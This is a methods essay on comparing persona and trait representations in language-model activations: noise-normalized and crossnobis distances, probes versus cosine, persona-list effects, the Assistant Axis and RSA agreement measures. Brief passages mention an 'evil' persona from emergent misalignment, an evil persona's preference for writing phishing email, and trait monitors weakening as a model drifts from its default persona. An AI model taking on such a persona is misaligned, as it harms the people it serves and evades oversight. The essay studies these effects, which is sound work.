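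## Which activation directions a distance should weight

A Euclidean distance weights every direction in the activations equally, even after cross-validation has removed the distance's average bias. If two personas differ along a direction that shifts with every new set of prompts, that difference adds as much to the distance as an equal difference along a stable direction. Neuroscientists often rescale the directions by their noise before computing the distance. Some persona researchers instead use a trained classifier to choose which directions to use.

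### Rescaling by the noise

Suppose a model has two units, and one pair of personas differs by (3, 1) and another pair by (1, 3). Both squared Euclidean distances are 10. If the noise in each pattern has a variance of 9 in the first unit and 1 in the second, the first pair differs mostly in the noisier unit. Noise normalization, also called whitening, divides each unit by the standard deviation of its noise, here 3 and 1. The differences become (1, 1) and (0.33, 3), with squared lengths of 2 and about 9.1.

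These are squared Mahalanobis distances. The general formula is

d² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where δ is the difference between two patterns and Σ is the noise covariance matrix, which holds each unit's noise variance and the covariance of every pair of units. Diedrichsen and colleagues describe the Mahalanobis distance as the information that the best linear decoder could extract if the noise is normally distributed. Such a decoder, guessing which of two personas produced one noisy pattern, would be right about 76% of the time for the first pair and 93% for the second.

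The noise covariances matter too. Suppose two units each have a noise variance of 1, and their noise correlation is 0.8. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared Euclidean length of 2, but their squared Mahalanobis lengths are 1.1 and 10. Noise usually moves these two units together, so a difference that moves them in opposite directions is less likely to be noise. Dividing each unit by its own standard deviation, which neuroscientists call univariate normalization, would leave both squared lengths at 2.

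The crossnobis distance combines this weighting with cross-validation. With δ̂₁ and δ̂₂ for the differences measured in two halves of the data, it is

crossnobis distance = δ̂₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ̂₂

If the halves gave (4, 1) and (2, 1) in the first example, the result would be 8/9 + 1 = 1.9. With M partitions, the researcher multiplies each partition's difference by the average difference from all the others and takes the mean:

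crossnobis distance = (1/M) Σₘ δ̂ₘᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ̂₋ₘ

The first Σ in this formula is a sum over partitions. Diedrichsen and colleagues also divide by the number of units to make brain regions of different sizes comparable. On average, the result equals the true squared Mahalanobis distance. As Caplette and Lippé point out, a Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance after noise normalization, so the same rules for splitting the data apply.

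### Estimating the noise covariance

Researchers estimate Σ from the data. In fMRI they use the residuals, the part of the recording that their statistical model leaves unexplained. For personas, a natural choice is the variation between system prompts for the same role. The researcher would average the responses under each system prompt, subtract the role's overall average, and pool these deviations over all roles.

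This leaves few samples. The five deviations for a role must add up to zero, so only four are independent, and the 275 roles of Lu and colleagues provide at most 1,100. More responses under the same prompts would not increase this number. In a model with 4,096 units, 1,100 deviations can cover at most 1,100 directions. The estimated noise in the other 3,000 or so is exactly zero, so the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by it, is undefined.

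A case with two units and two prompts shows the problem. The two deviations always lie on one line, so the estimated noise along that line is positive and the noise at right angles to it is zero, whatever the truth may be. If both units have an estimated variance of 1, the estimated covariance is also 1 (or −1), and a difference of (1, −1) appears infinitely large. The usual remedy is to shrink the estimate towards a simpler matrix that has only the variances:

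Σ̃ = h × diag(Σ̂) + (1 − h) × Σ̂

Here diag(Σ̂) is the estimate with all its covariances set to zero, and h sets the amount of shrinkage. Diedrichsen and colleagues report that an h of about 0.4 usually works well for fMRI. In the example, that value lowers the covariance from 1 to 0.6, which gives squared distances of 1.25 for (1, 1) and 5 for (1, −1). If the noise in the two units is actually uncorrelated, both squared distances should be 2, so the shrunken estimate is still wrong, but it is usable. The best h for language models may be quite different.

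Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), a paper on measuring how confident language-model classifiers should be, offers principal component analysis as a first step, keeping enough components for 95% of the variance. Using fewer dimensions makes the covariance easier to estimate, but it drops the directions with the least variance, where small differences between personas may be the most reliable. In the first example, dropping the quieter unit would change the squared distances from 2 and 9.1 to 1 and 0.11, reversing their order.

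The distances also depend on which data the covariance is computed from. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* projects activations onto persona vectors and applies "Mahalanobis whitening" to the resulting scores, using the scores' own covariance. This puts the personas on a common scale, but that covariance includes real changes in the personas as well as noise. Whitening role vectors in the same way can erase all the structure in the distances between them. If a researcher whitened 275 role vectors by their own covariance, without shrinkage and in a space of at least 274 dimensions, every pair would be exactly the same distance apart.

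### Mixed results in brain data

Like *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis*, *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* recommends noise normalization, which it considers critical for detecting differences between individual stimuli. But Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, found that the benefit depends on the dataset. They reanalysed three fMRI experiments using correlation distance, classifier accuracy, and cross-validated Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances. (They computed their Mahalanobis distance from a different covariance, so they could test it with and without noise normalization.)

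| Stimuli | Participants | Brain region | Split-half reliability within participants | Agreement between participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 striped patterns | 10 | Early visual cortex | Rose for all four measures | Rose for all but classifier accuracy |
| 54 pictures of objects | 14 | Object-selective visual cortex | Rose for the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances only | Rose for all but classifier accuracy |
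| 75 videos of people touching someone or something | 21 | Temporoparietal junction, involved in social thinking | Fell overall | Fell for all four measures |

In the video experiment, normalization also weakened the match between the brain data and the division of the videos into social and non-social touch. Too little data probably wasn't the cause, even though the experiment had only six scanning runs. When Ritchie and colleagues cut the first experiment from twelve runs to six, normalization still made both distances more reliable. Univariate normalization had no significant effect on reliability in the video experiment, so the harm seems to come from the covariances.

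Noise normalization should help most when the noise is strong in a few directions. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences* gives an example from a region of prefrontal cortex, where most of the variation between trials lay along one dimension. A simple average over the region was sensitive to that dimension, while weights that accounted for the covariance were largely insensitive to it.

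Normalization can do harm when the supposed noise contains signal. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that standard statistical models don't capture how the brain's response changes during a video, so some of that response may end up in the residuals. A persona study could make the same mistake by counting all variation between questions as noise. If a zealot persona stands out only on questions about loyalty, normalization would give less weight to the directions in which the zealotry shows.

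Ritchie and colleagues argue that the choice to normalize should depend on the research question and on what is known about the noise. A persona researcher can at least compute the split-half reliability of the dissimilarity matrix with and without normalization. This check is worthwhile even in a study committed to crossnobis distances. *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* used these distances to compare patients' brain maps of their fingers with typical maps, then tested whether the patients' distances were less stable across runs, since noisier data could also make a map look atypical.

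### When cosine misses persona information

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether weighting all directions equally hides differences between personas. They wrote 30 characters who varied in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each played every character in four 15-turn conversations on each of five topics, for a total of 600 conversations per model. The researchers recorded the activation just before each reply and tried to identify the character from it.

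A linear probe, a classifier that scores each character by a weighted sum of the units, did much better than looking up the ten activations with the highest cosine similarity. A second test repeated the cosine method using only ten dimensions, either the ten directions that mattered most to the probe (the supervised subspace) or the first ten principal components. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks an activation from the right character above one from another character. Guessing would score 0.5.

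| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, supervised subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The supervised subspace closed 59% to 69% of the gap between cosine and the probe. Using the principal components did slightly worse than using every dimension, so the directions in which activations vary most are not the ones that best separate these characters. Anisotropy doesn't explain the gap either, since centering changed the cosine scores by less than 0.005 and removing up to 25 of the largest components didn't raise them. However, the probe also rescaled the individual units before fitting its weights, which none of these corrections does.

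The gap was much smaller for single sentences. Sun and colleagues compared the characters' five emotions with the five sentiment levels of SST-5, a standard set of labelled sentences. The supervised subspace raised the AUC by between 0.095 and 0.154 for emotions, but changed it by between −0.063 and +0.013 for sentences. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the sentence test had about a ninth of the data and cosine was already close to the probe, which left little room for improvement. When they cut the emotion data to the same size, the gains shrank to between 0.046 and 0.081, still more than any model gained on sentences. The experiment doesn't establish whether the cause is the assigned character, the long conversation or something else.

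Sun and colleagues also set stability criteria in advance, and some of the models failed them. One criterion required the AUC within a fixed supervised subspace to vary by no more than 0.03 over a conversation. It fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, and held steady only in Qwen. Another required the gain from using a supervised subspace to change by no more than 0.05 between the first turn and the last, but in Llama it changed by 0.053.

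Qwen and Mistral met the second criterion, but their gains were close to zero at both ends of the conversation. On the first turn, the supervised subspace lowered their AUC by 0.005 and 0.003, respectively. A single turn has 600 activations, compared with 9,000 for all turns, so the probe may have had too little data to find useful directions. Researchers with a small persona dataset may therefore gain nothing from a supervised subspace.

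### Would noise normalization close the gap?

Sun and colleagues did not test noise normalization, but there is reason to expect it to help. If the noise is normally distributed with the same covariance Σ for every character, the best weights for telling character a from character b are Σ⁻¹(a − b). The Mahalanobis distance uses the same weighting and does not require training a classifier on the characters.

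Whitening would probably not be enough for the nearest-neighbour test, because it gives every dimension the same amount of noise, including the thousands in which two characters may not differ at all. In the earlier example, two characters had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9.1. With 4,096 dimensions, an activation from one of them would be nearer to a second activation from the same character than to one from the other character only about 52% of the time. If ten dimensions held the whole difference and the researcher used only those, the figure would rise to about 74%.

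Averaging also reduces this problem, and persona researchers usually compare averages over hundreds of responses. Cosine similarity may therefore work better for role vectors than it did for Sun and colleagues' single activations. A researcher could test this by averaging the activations for each of the 30 characters and computing crossnobis distances between the averages, with different topics in each half of the data. If normalization recovers the information the probe uses, the characters with the smallest distances should be the ones the probe most often confuses.

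### Directions of high variance

A study of personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B also found that the directions carrying persona information differ from those with the most variance. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had the model answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). They then gave the model the resulting descriptions with ten unrelated questions and recorded its activations. For each trait, they used regression to find the direction that best predicted the score and compared it with the direction of greatest variance. The two were nearly at right angles at the last token of the prompt.

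That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The result shows that the high-variance directions align with the traits no better than random directions would, but not that they align worse. The regression also had little data. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, and ten questions on a five-point scale allow at most 41 different totals per trait. Many directions would fit 41 points perfectly. Still, the regression directions separated adjectives associated with the high end of each trait from those associated with the low end, even though the regression had not used these adjectives.

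Both studies suggest caution about describing a set of personas by its first few principal components. Those components capture the directions in which the vectors vary most, but a trait that matters to the researcher may lie mostly along other directions.

### Curved distances between personas

*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) argues that even a well-weighted straight-line distance is wrong because personas lie on a curved surface within the activation space. It proposes a geodesic distance, which is measured along that surface, just as the distance between two cities is measured along the ground rather than through the Earth. The method links each persona to its nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path through those links.

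Xu and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 personas and three models of similar size to those of Sun and colleagues. For each persona, they averaged the activations from 40 questions and subtracted a neutral baseline. They used answers to a separate set of 150 questions about everyday situations to build 10,000 triplets, each with a persona, one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently. They then counted how often the similar persona was closer under each distance. In Llama, this happened 62.1% of the time with Euclidean distance, 64.3% with Mahalanobis distance, 65.8% with a path through neighbours using Euclidean steps, and 68.2% with the full geodesic distance. The order was the same in the other two models, where the full geodesic distance scored 5.5 and 5.1 percentage points higher than Euclidean distance. The best score is modest, given that each triplet compares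 one of the most similar 5% of personas with one of the least similar 20%.

Xu and colleagues measure how much neighbouring personas vary in each direction and give more weight to directions with less variation, on the grounds that unusual differences should count for more. This is also not noise normalization, because the weights depend on variation between personas and not on a measurement of noise. The method risks giving heavy weight to directions where most of the variation is noise, since those may also be directions in which personas vary little. They limit this risk by using only the 15 to 23 strongest local directions.

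Sampling noise can make a flat arrangement look curved. Suppose eleven personas lie on a straight line, one unit apart, and noise adds 1 to every squared distance. The direct distance between the ends is then about √101 = 10.05, while a path through all the neighbours has ten steps of about √2 each, or 14.1 in total, making it 1.4 times as long. Xu and colleagues consider their method most useful when this ratio of path length to direct distance is above 1.2, as it is for about 60% of random pairs. Linking more distant personas would reduce the effect of noise on the ratio, but we would still need an estimate of the noise to tell how much of the ratio reflects real curvature.

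Noise alone would not help a distance predict behaviour, so the higher scores need another explanation, such as curvature. Averaging is also possible, because a path through many neighbours combines information from many personas, which could cancel some of the noise even on a flat surface. The paper's checks don't separate these two explanations. One check shows that the curvature estimates don't depend on how densely the personas are packed, but it doesn't address error in each persona's vector. Another tests the method on artificial surfaces with added noise, where the correlation with the true distances fell from 0.94 to 0.89 as the noise increased. Those surfaces are curved, so the test can't show whether the method would find curvature in flat, noisy data.

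A direct test would be to generate flat data with the same overall covariance as the personas, add noise estimated from two halves of the questions, and run the same analysis. Xu and colleagues could also repeat their experiment with 20, 40 and 80 questions per persona. If the advantage over Mahalanobis distance shrinks as more questions make the vectors more precise, much of it probably comes from averaging out noise.

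### Can a trained metric build in the answer?

Researchers use labels to choose the directions in a supervised subspace, so the subspace may produce the grouping they had in mind. Suppose someone randomly divides 30 personas into a red team and a blue team and trains a probe to tell the teams apart. If the model represents every persona distinctly, the probe can learn which ones are red, and it will also identify the right team in new conversations with the same personas. Distances along the probe's direction will then show two clear clusters, although the teams are arbitrary.

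Sun and colleagues kept each conversation entirely in either the training data or the test data, so the probe couldn't rely on recognizing a particular conversation. But the same 30 characters and five topics appeared in both. The results therefore show that a probe can recognize characters from its training data, but not that its ten directions would measure the similarity of new ones. The probe may also have learned the wording of each character's system prompt, because the same text preceded all of that character's conversations.

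This objection applies less to noise normalization, which uses labels only to group responses by persona and doesn't need to know which personas should be alike. In the example with random teams, nothing in the method would cause it to separate red from blue.

Researchers can test a supervised metric on personas and prompts not used to train it. For example, they could train the probe on 20 characters, then measure the distances between ten others using new prompts and questions. A direction trained on random teams would sort the new characters no better than chance. If a subspace trained on real labels still gave more reliable distances and still placed formal characters near each other, memorization of the training characters could not explain the result. The new characters may also differ in ways that the first 20 did not, and the subspace would miss those differences, so researchers need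 to compare a small distance within it with the distance in the full space.

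## How results depend on which personas are compared

Even with perfect measurements, the results of a persona comparison depend on which personas the researcher includes, what each one is contrasted with, and the context in which the model plays them.

### What changes with the set

Suppose a researcher has measured a pirate persona and a smuggler persona exactly, then adds fifty personas with office jobs to the study. The Euclidean distance between the pirate and the smuggler stays the same because it depends only on their two vectors. Many other measures also depend on the rest of the set, as centered cosines did in the earlier example with four personas.

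| Measure | Does it change when other personas join the set? |
|---|---|
| True Euclidean distance between two personas | No |
| Raw cosine between two personas | No |
| Centered cosine between two personas | Yes, because the mean moves |
| Assistant Axis | Yes, because the average of the other characters moves |
| Distance along a path through neighbouring personas | Yes, because a new persona can open a shorter path |
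| Principal components | Yes, because the variance in each direction changes |
| Correlation between two dissimilarity matrices | Yes, because new pairs enter it |

Adding a distinct group of personas can greatly change the correlation between two models' persona distances. Suppose the distances among ten office workers have a correlation of 0 between the models. A researcher then adds ten monsters, and the distances among them are also uncorrelated between the models. Within each group, the distances have a standard deviation of 1. In both models, an office worker and a monster are on average 4 units farther apart than two members of the same group. The distances between office workers and monsters also have a standard deviation of 1, and their variation around the average is uncorrelated between the models. Of the 190 pairs, 100 now combine an office worker with a monster. The difference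 between the two kinds of pair adds a shared variance of 0.526 × 0.474 × 4² = 3.99 to the unshared variance of 1, so the correlation across all pairs rises to 3.99/4.99 = 0.80.

Both correlations are correct. The 0.80 shows that both models separate office workers from monsters, but their representations do not match within either group. A study that reports one correlation for a mixed set should therefore also report the correlation within each group.

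### The persona space of Lu and colleagues

The best-known results that depend on a set of personas come from Lu and colleagues, who ran principal component analysis on their centered role vectors and called the result a "persona space". They found that a few components explain most of the variance. Reaching 70% took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. It would have taken 313 in Gemma if its 448 vectors had varied equally in every available direction. Noise spreads variance over many directions, so the gap between Gemma and Llama may partly reflect how noisy each model's vectors are.

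To compare the models, Lu and colleagues calculated the cosine between every role vector and a given component in each model, then correlated these role loadings between models. For the first component, which runs from fantastical characters to Assistant-like roles, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. When they projected the default Assistant onto this component, it was near one end, within 3% of the roles' full range. On the other nine of the top ten components, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

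The models agreed less on the later components. In both Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as swarm and hive, to individuals, such as teenager, and the two models' loadings correlate at 0.89. Gemma's second component correlates with theirs at less than 0.61. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and Gemma's is nearly unrelated to either.

The Assistant Axis has a cosine with the first component above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. This is a strong match for vectors with so many dimensions, but a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, at which only half of the axis's squared length lies along the component. In their January 2026 preprint, Lu and colleagues described the axis as the leading component of persona space. The abstract of the later conference version instead calls it an axis in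 the models' activation space, a description they can defend whatever list of roles they use.

### How the list determines the first component

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, and variance depends on how many personas lie at each end. Take a set in which one direction separates office workers, at +1, from mythical creatures, at −1. If a share p of the personas are office workers, the mean is 2p − 1 and the variance is

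1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p)

With ten office workers and ten creatures, the office workers' share, p, is 0.5, and the variance along the direction that separates the two groups is 1. With one office worker and nineteen creatures, p is 0.05 and the variance is 0.19. A second, uncorrelated direction, from solitary to sociable, might have a variance of 0.5 in both sets. The leading component would then separate office workers from creatures in the balanced set, but solitary personas from sociable ones in the other, even though office workers and creatures are 2 units apart along the first direction in both sets. The leading component switches when the office workers' share falls below about 15% or rises above about 85%.

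If two models represent these personas identically, their first components will match perfectly with either list, though the component will mean something different with each. Likewise, the correlations above 0.92 show only that Gemma, Qwen and Llama arrange one particular list of roles very similarly along their main direction. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write that list, and all three models received the same system prompts and questions. A list with few fantastical characters might have produced equally strong agreement on a different direction.

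However, results can still differ between models when the same list of personas is used. Lu and colleagues found that in the base model Llama 3.1 70B, the default activation did not lie at one end of the first component. The Assistant-like component in the other models therefore depends on those models as well as on the list.

Weak agreement can also mislead. Suppose one model's second and third components have variances of 0.50 and 0.45, and the same two directions in another model have variances of 0.45 and 0.50. The components will be in the opposite order in the second model, so matching them by rank will give a correlation of zero even though the two arrangements are nearly identical. This could partly explain the poor match between Gemma's third component and the others. Comparing the whole space spanned by the first few components would avoid the problem.

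The way Lu and colleagues handled partial role-playing may also have helped the Assistant-like direction come first. Each of the 275 roles yields at most one "fully" role-playing vector, so at least 173 of Gemma's 448 vectors (39%) must be "somewhat" role-playing vectors. The minimum is 188 in Qwen (41%) and 102 in Llama (27%). The "somewhat" vectors average responses in which the model still identifies itself as an AI, so many of them probably lie towards the Assistant end. In the toy example, shares between 27% and 41% give the first direction a variance between 0.79 and 0.97, well above the other direction's 0.5. Repeating the analysis with only the "fully" role-playing vectors would show how much the "somewhat" vectors affect the result.

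### Results from other lists

Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. It took four components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. The first component again ran from Assistant-like traits, such as conscientious and methodical, to traits such as flippant and bitter. This makes it less likely that the Assistant-like direction was an accident of the role list. But Claude Sonnet 4 helped write both lists, so the same biases may have shaped which roles and traits were included.

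*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* uses a different list, made up of 385 trait scales, such as "cowardly–brave", from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. In Qwen 2.5-7B, the first component of the trait vectors corresponds to intellectual competence and explains 37% of the variance, and the second corresponds to social warmth and explains 22%. Psychologists have long found these same two dimensions in people's impressions of one another. The competence component may be nearly the same as the Assistant-like direction, since analysts and evaluators are meant to be competent. Computing both directions in the same model and taking their cosine would show whether it is.

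A small, unusual set of personas can produce an entirely different first component. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) studied six personas. One uses emoji, one writes in capitals, two are based on Indian and Chinese culture, one refuses requests and one is frustrated. The first component runs from refusal to frustration. Malik and ElSherief chose these personas partly for their distinct positions in the model's activation space. This suits their aim of testing a method for strengthening or weakening a persona, but a set chosen this way cannot show how far apart personas typically are.

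### Why random subsets are not enough

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* provides the best evidence that the Assistant Axis is stable. Its English axis, computed from a random 30 roles and 50 questions, has a cosine of 0.964 with the published axis. This shows that 30 roles are enough to estimate the average of the original list, but it doesn't test the choice of list, because a random subset tends to have the same mix of characters as the full list. In the toy example, suppose half the full list is office workers and a researcher draws 30 personas from it at random. The leading component would switch only if the subset had four or fewer office workers, or 26 or more, which would happen in fewer than one in 10,000 draws.

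The Assistant Axis is a difference between two averages, so it does not switch suddenly as a principal component can, but it can still turn a long way if the mix of personas changes. Suppose each persona is at −1 (creatures) or +1 (office workers) on one direction and at −0.71 (solitary) or +0.71 (sociable) on another, and the default Assistant is at (1, 0). If the list is evenly balanced, the average persona is at (0, 0) and the axis is (1, 0). Random subsets of 30 personas would typically give an axis with a cosine of about 0.99 to this one. If instead 95% of the personas are office workers and 80% are solitary, the average moves to (0.9, −0.42) and the axis becomes (0.1, 0.42). Its cosine with the original axis is only 0.23, and it mostly separates sociable personas from solitary ones.

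The five roles that gave a cosine of 0.831 in the 31-language study came from the far end of the published axis. A harder test would use roles chosen without reference to the axis, such as a list of ordinary occupations.

### What each trait is contrasted with

The choice of negative pole also affects how similar two trait vectors appear. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Chen and colleagues' method to make ten trait vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, with cosines near zero, but some of the cosines are far from zero. Calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.751, outgoing and careless have 0.635, and calm and careless have −0.714. They attribute these values to cultural stereotypes in the training data, such as the idea that calm people are reliable.

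They also report strongly negative cosines between opposite traits, such as consistent and inventive, and take this as confirmation that the model treats the traits as opposites. But much of this result follows from how the prompts are written. The "consistent" vector contrasts a positive prompt requesting traditional and established methods with a negative prompt requesting innovative and novel ones, so it runs from inventive to consistent. If the "inventive" vector uses the reverse contrast, the two must point in nearly opposite directions.

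Subtracting two traits from each other gives opposite vectors, even if the traits are unrelated. For example, a model's neutral behaviour might be at (0, 0), consistent behaviour at (1, 0) and inventive behaviour at (0, 1). The vectors from neutral to each trait are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If the researcher instead subtracts each trait from the other, the vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is −1.

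The similarity between calm and dependable needs another explanation, since neither is the other's negative pole. One possibility is that both describe the model's ordinary behaviour. Without any steering, a judge model scored its responses at 96.1 out of 100 for calmness and 93.5 for dependability. The responses on the positive side of both contrasts are therefore probably close to the default Assistant's, and the two vectors mainly record how nervous and careless responses depart from it. Suppose each departure consists of a shared part s, such as a general break with the Assistant's usual style, and a part of its own with length u, all at right angles. The cosine between the vectors is then

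‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + u²)

A shared part making up three quarters of the squared length would produce a cosine of 0.75. This is compatible with the stereotype explanation, but it would make the result less specific to calmness and dependability.

The steering experiments in *PERSONA* give some support to the idea of a shared part specific to neither trait. The nervous and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.601. Adding the nervous vector at a strength of 2 raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 but the carelessness score only from 2.8 to 18.2. If the two vectors have similar lengths, this moved the model as far in the careless direction as adding the careless vector at a strength of about 1.2. Yet adding the careless vector at a strength of only 1 raised carelessness to 83.8. Most of what the vectors share therefore doesn't seem to make responses careless. The lengths may differ, though,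 and other parts of the nervous vector may reduce carelessness.

A researcher could instead measure how the nervous and careless responses differ from the default Assistant's, then check whether the two differences remain similar after removing the part along the Assistant Axis. This would be less useful for calm and dependable, because the default is so close to both that their differences from it would be small and noisy.

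### The same trait in different personas

Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model plays its default Assistant, then use them to monitor or steer the model in other roles. This assumes that a trait has the same direction in every persona. If P is the effect of a persona, T the effect of a trait and I an effect specific to that combination, then

activation = base + P + T + I

Subtracting a persona's activation without the trait from its activation with the trait removes the base and P, which leaves T + I. The pirate and the diplomat therefore have the same assertiveness vector when the I term is zero, but their vectors differ substantially when it is large.

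*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this by extracting trait vectors again while the model plays other personas. It finds that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends materially on the active persona, and that the differences are consistent across traits and personas. It also finds that these differences correspond to differences in steering and in how well probes detect the trait, which noise wouldn't explain. Monitoring may therefore work less well when it is most needed, as a model moves away from its default persona.

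Some of the difference may come from the text. An assertive pirate shouts orders while an assertive diplomat calmly sets out terms, so their responses differ in wording and tone. The average activation reflects these differences as well as whatever the model represents about assertiveness.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* found that its results also depended on the characters in its prompts. Each prompt combined a trait with a character known for it, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". Vectors extracted for the same trait with different pairs of characters had a median correlation of only 0.595.

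Using characters also changed the study's main result, the match between the model's trait matrix and one from human ratings. On the 220 traits that worked with every prompting method, the correlation was 0.775 with character names and 0.635 with traits alone. Names may help by producing clearer examples of each trait. But part of the gain could come from the design, because each trait's characters were chosen by their human ratings. Two traits that people see in the same characters, such as cunning and sly, would tend to share characters in their prompts. The model would then play the same characters for both traits, which would make the two vectors more alike. The correlation with traits alone avoids this problem and is still substantial.

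Personas also appear to share some directions. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction that reflects which tasks a model prefers. They identified it using only the Assistant, but it also steered the choices of six other personas. According to Beckmann and Butlin, activation along this direction is weak when the Assistant considers writing a phishing email and strong when an evil persona does. The model appears to use the same direction to represent each persona's preferences, even though those preferences differ.

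The two findings are compatible if T and I are both substantial. A shared T would let one vector steer many personas, while I would make each persona's vector somewhat different. Successful steering does not rule out a large I, since vectors that point in quite different directions can steer a model equally well. To estimate the size of I, a researcher could extract a trait vector twice under each persona with new prompts and questions. Disagreement between the two extractions under one persona reflects noise, and any additional disagreement between personas comes from I.

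### An argument about minds that relies on a list of roles

Beckmann and Butlin use the results of Lu and colleagues in a philosophical argument about which entities associated with a language model, if any, should count as minds. One candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs through a single conversation. They propose two others based on personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation in which the helpful Assistant gives way to a very different character contains two minds. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that a model uses whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation.

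One of Beckmann and Butlin's three hypotheses about personas is that a model's general character depends on its position in a low-dimensional persona space. The evidence is that a few components explain 70% of the variance between roles. They conclude that the seemingly endless catalogue of characters is "surface variation on a handful of dimensions". This matters for interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. A theory with a few dimensions and a few stable regions could make useful predictions, whereas one with a separate mind for every possible character would be unmanageable.

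Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that this evidence comes from a single study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. The mix of roles is another reason for caution, because a very distinctive persona can contribute little variance. Suppose 274 roles share the same position along some direction and one role lies 10 units away. The variance along that direction is 10² × (1/275) × (274/275) = 0.36. An even split between −1 and +1 has a variance of 1, even though the two groups are only 2 units apart. An analysis that kept only the largest components could therefore miss the lone persona, although it might have the best claim to be a separate mind. Beckmann and Butlin treat the "evil" persona of emergent misalignment as one of the clearest cases of a distinct persona, and its importance does not depend on how many villainous roles a study includes.

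The components of persona space also describe only part of a model's activity. Lu and colleagues measured ordinary Assistant responses from a large set of real conversations and found that the components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. They suggest that the rest concerns the content and syntax of the responses, but some of it could be differences in character that the roles they used did not bring out.

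The persona-based views depend only partly on the space being low-dimensional. Beckmann and Butlin also rely on evidence that single directions can change behaviour across many contexts and that models tend to settle into a few stable personas. If a better list of personas required 50 dimensions instead of 4, predicting behaviour from personas would be harder, but distinct personas could still exist. Conversely, a low-dimensional space could be smooth, with no boundaries between one mind and another.

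### Choosing and varying the list

A study that makes claims about personas in general needs to state which population its personas come from, such as every occupation in a national register, the characters in a catalogue of fiction, or the system prompts that companies actually give a model. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* comes close to doing this for traits, because it starts from an existing inventory and publishes rules for which scales to keep. For example, each scale needs at least ten characters with average ratings near either end, and it must describe a disposition rather than a physical feature or an occupation. Other researchers can dispute these rules or apply them to a new inventory, which is harder to do with a list from an open-ended exchange with a language model.

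Resampling then shows how much a result depends on which personas the researcher drew. The researcher repeatedly draws a new set from the list, recomputes the result and reports how much it varies. The "fully" and "somewhat" versions of a role should be drawn together, since they are not independent. Resampling measures uncertainty about the stated population, but it cannot show what the list leaves out.

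To test how much a result depends on the choice of personas, a researcher has to vary the set deliberately. With the role vectors of Lu and colleagues, one could sort the roles into groups such as occupations, personality types and mythical beings, then repeat the analysis with each group removed in turn. One could also weight the groups differently, so that mythical beings count for anything from 10% to 90% of the set. Neither test requires new responses from the models. If the first component kept its meaning across most of this range, we could be much more confident that it describes the models and not just the list of roles. If its meaning changed when mythical beings counted for 30%, readers would need to know that figure to judge how far the original result applies.

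New lists would test more than reweighting the original can, because they could include characters that nobody thought of the first time. Several people and several language models could each write a list independently from the same description of the population. Role loadings can't be correlated across lists with different roles, but within each model the components are directions in the same activation space, so a researcher can compare them directly.

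## Testing whether two sets of distances agree

The last step of RSA compares two dissimilarity matrices for the same conditions. The researcher has to choose a measure of agreement, then judge whether the result would hold for other personas and other language models.

### What each measure ignores

Suppose the distances among the pirate, judge and poet personas are 10, 20 and 30 in one model. The table compares these with the distances in three other models.

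| Distances in the other model | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110, 120, 130 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10, 20, 300 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

None of the three measures depends on the overall scale of the distances, which is useful because some models have much longer activations than others. Adding a constant to every distance doesn't affect Pearson correlation either, and Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the distances.

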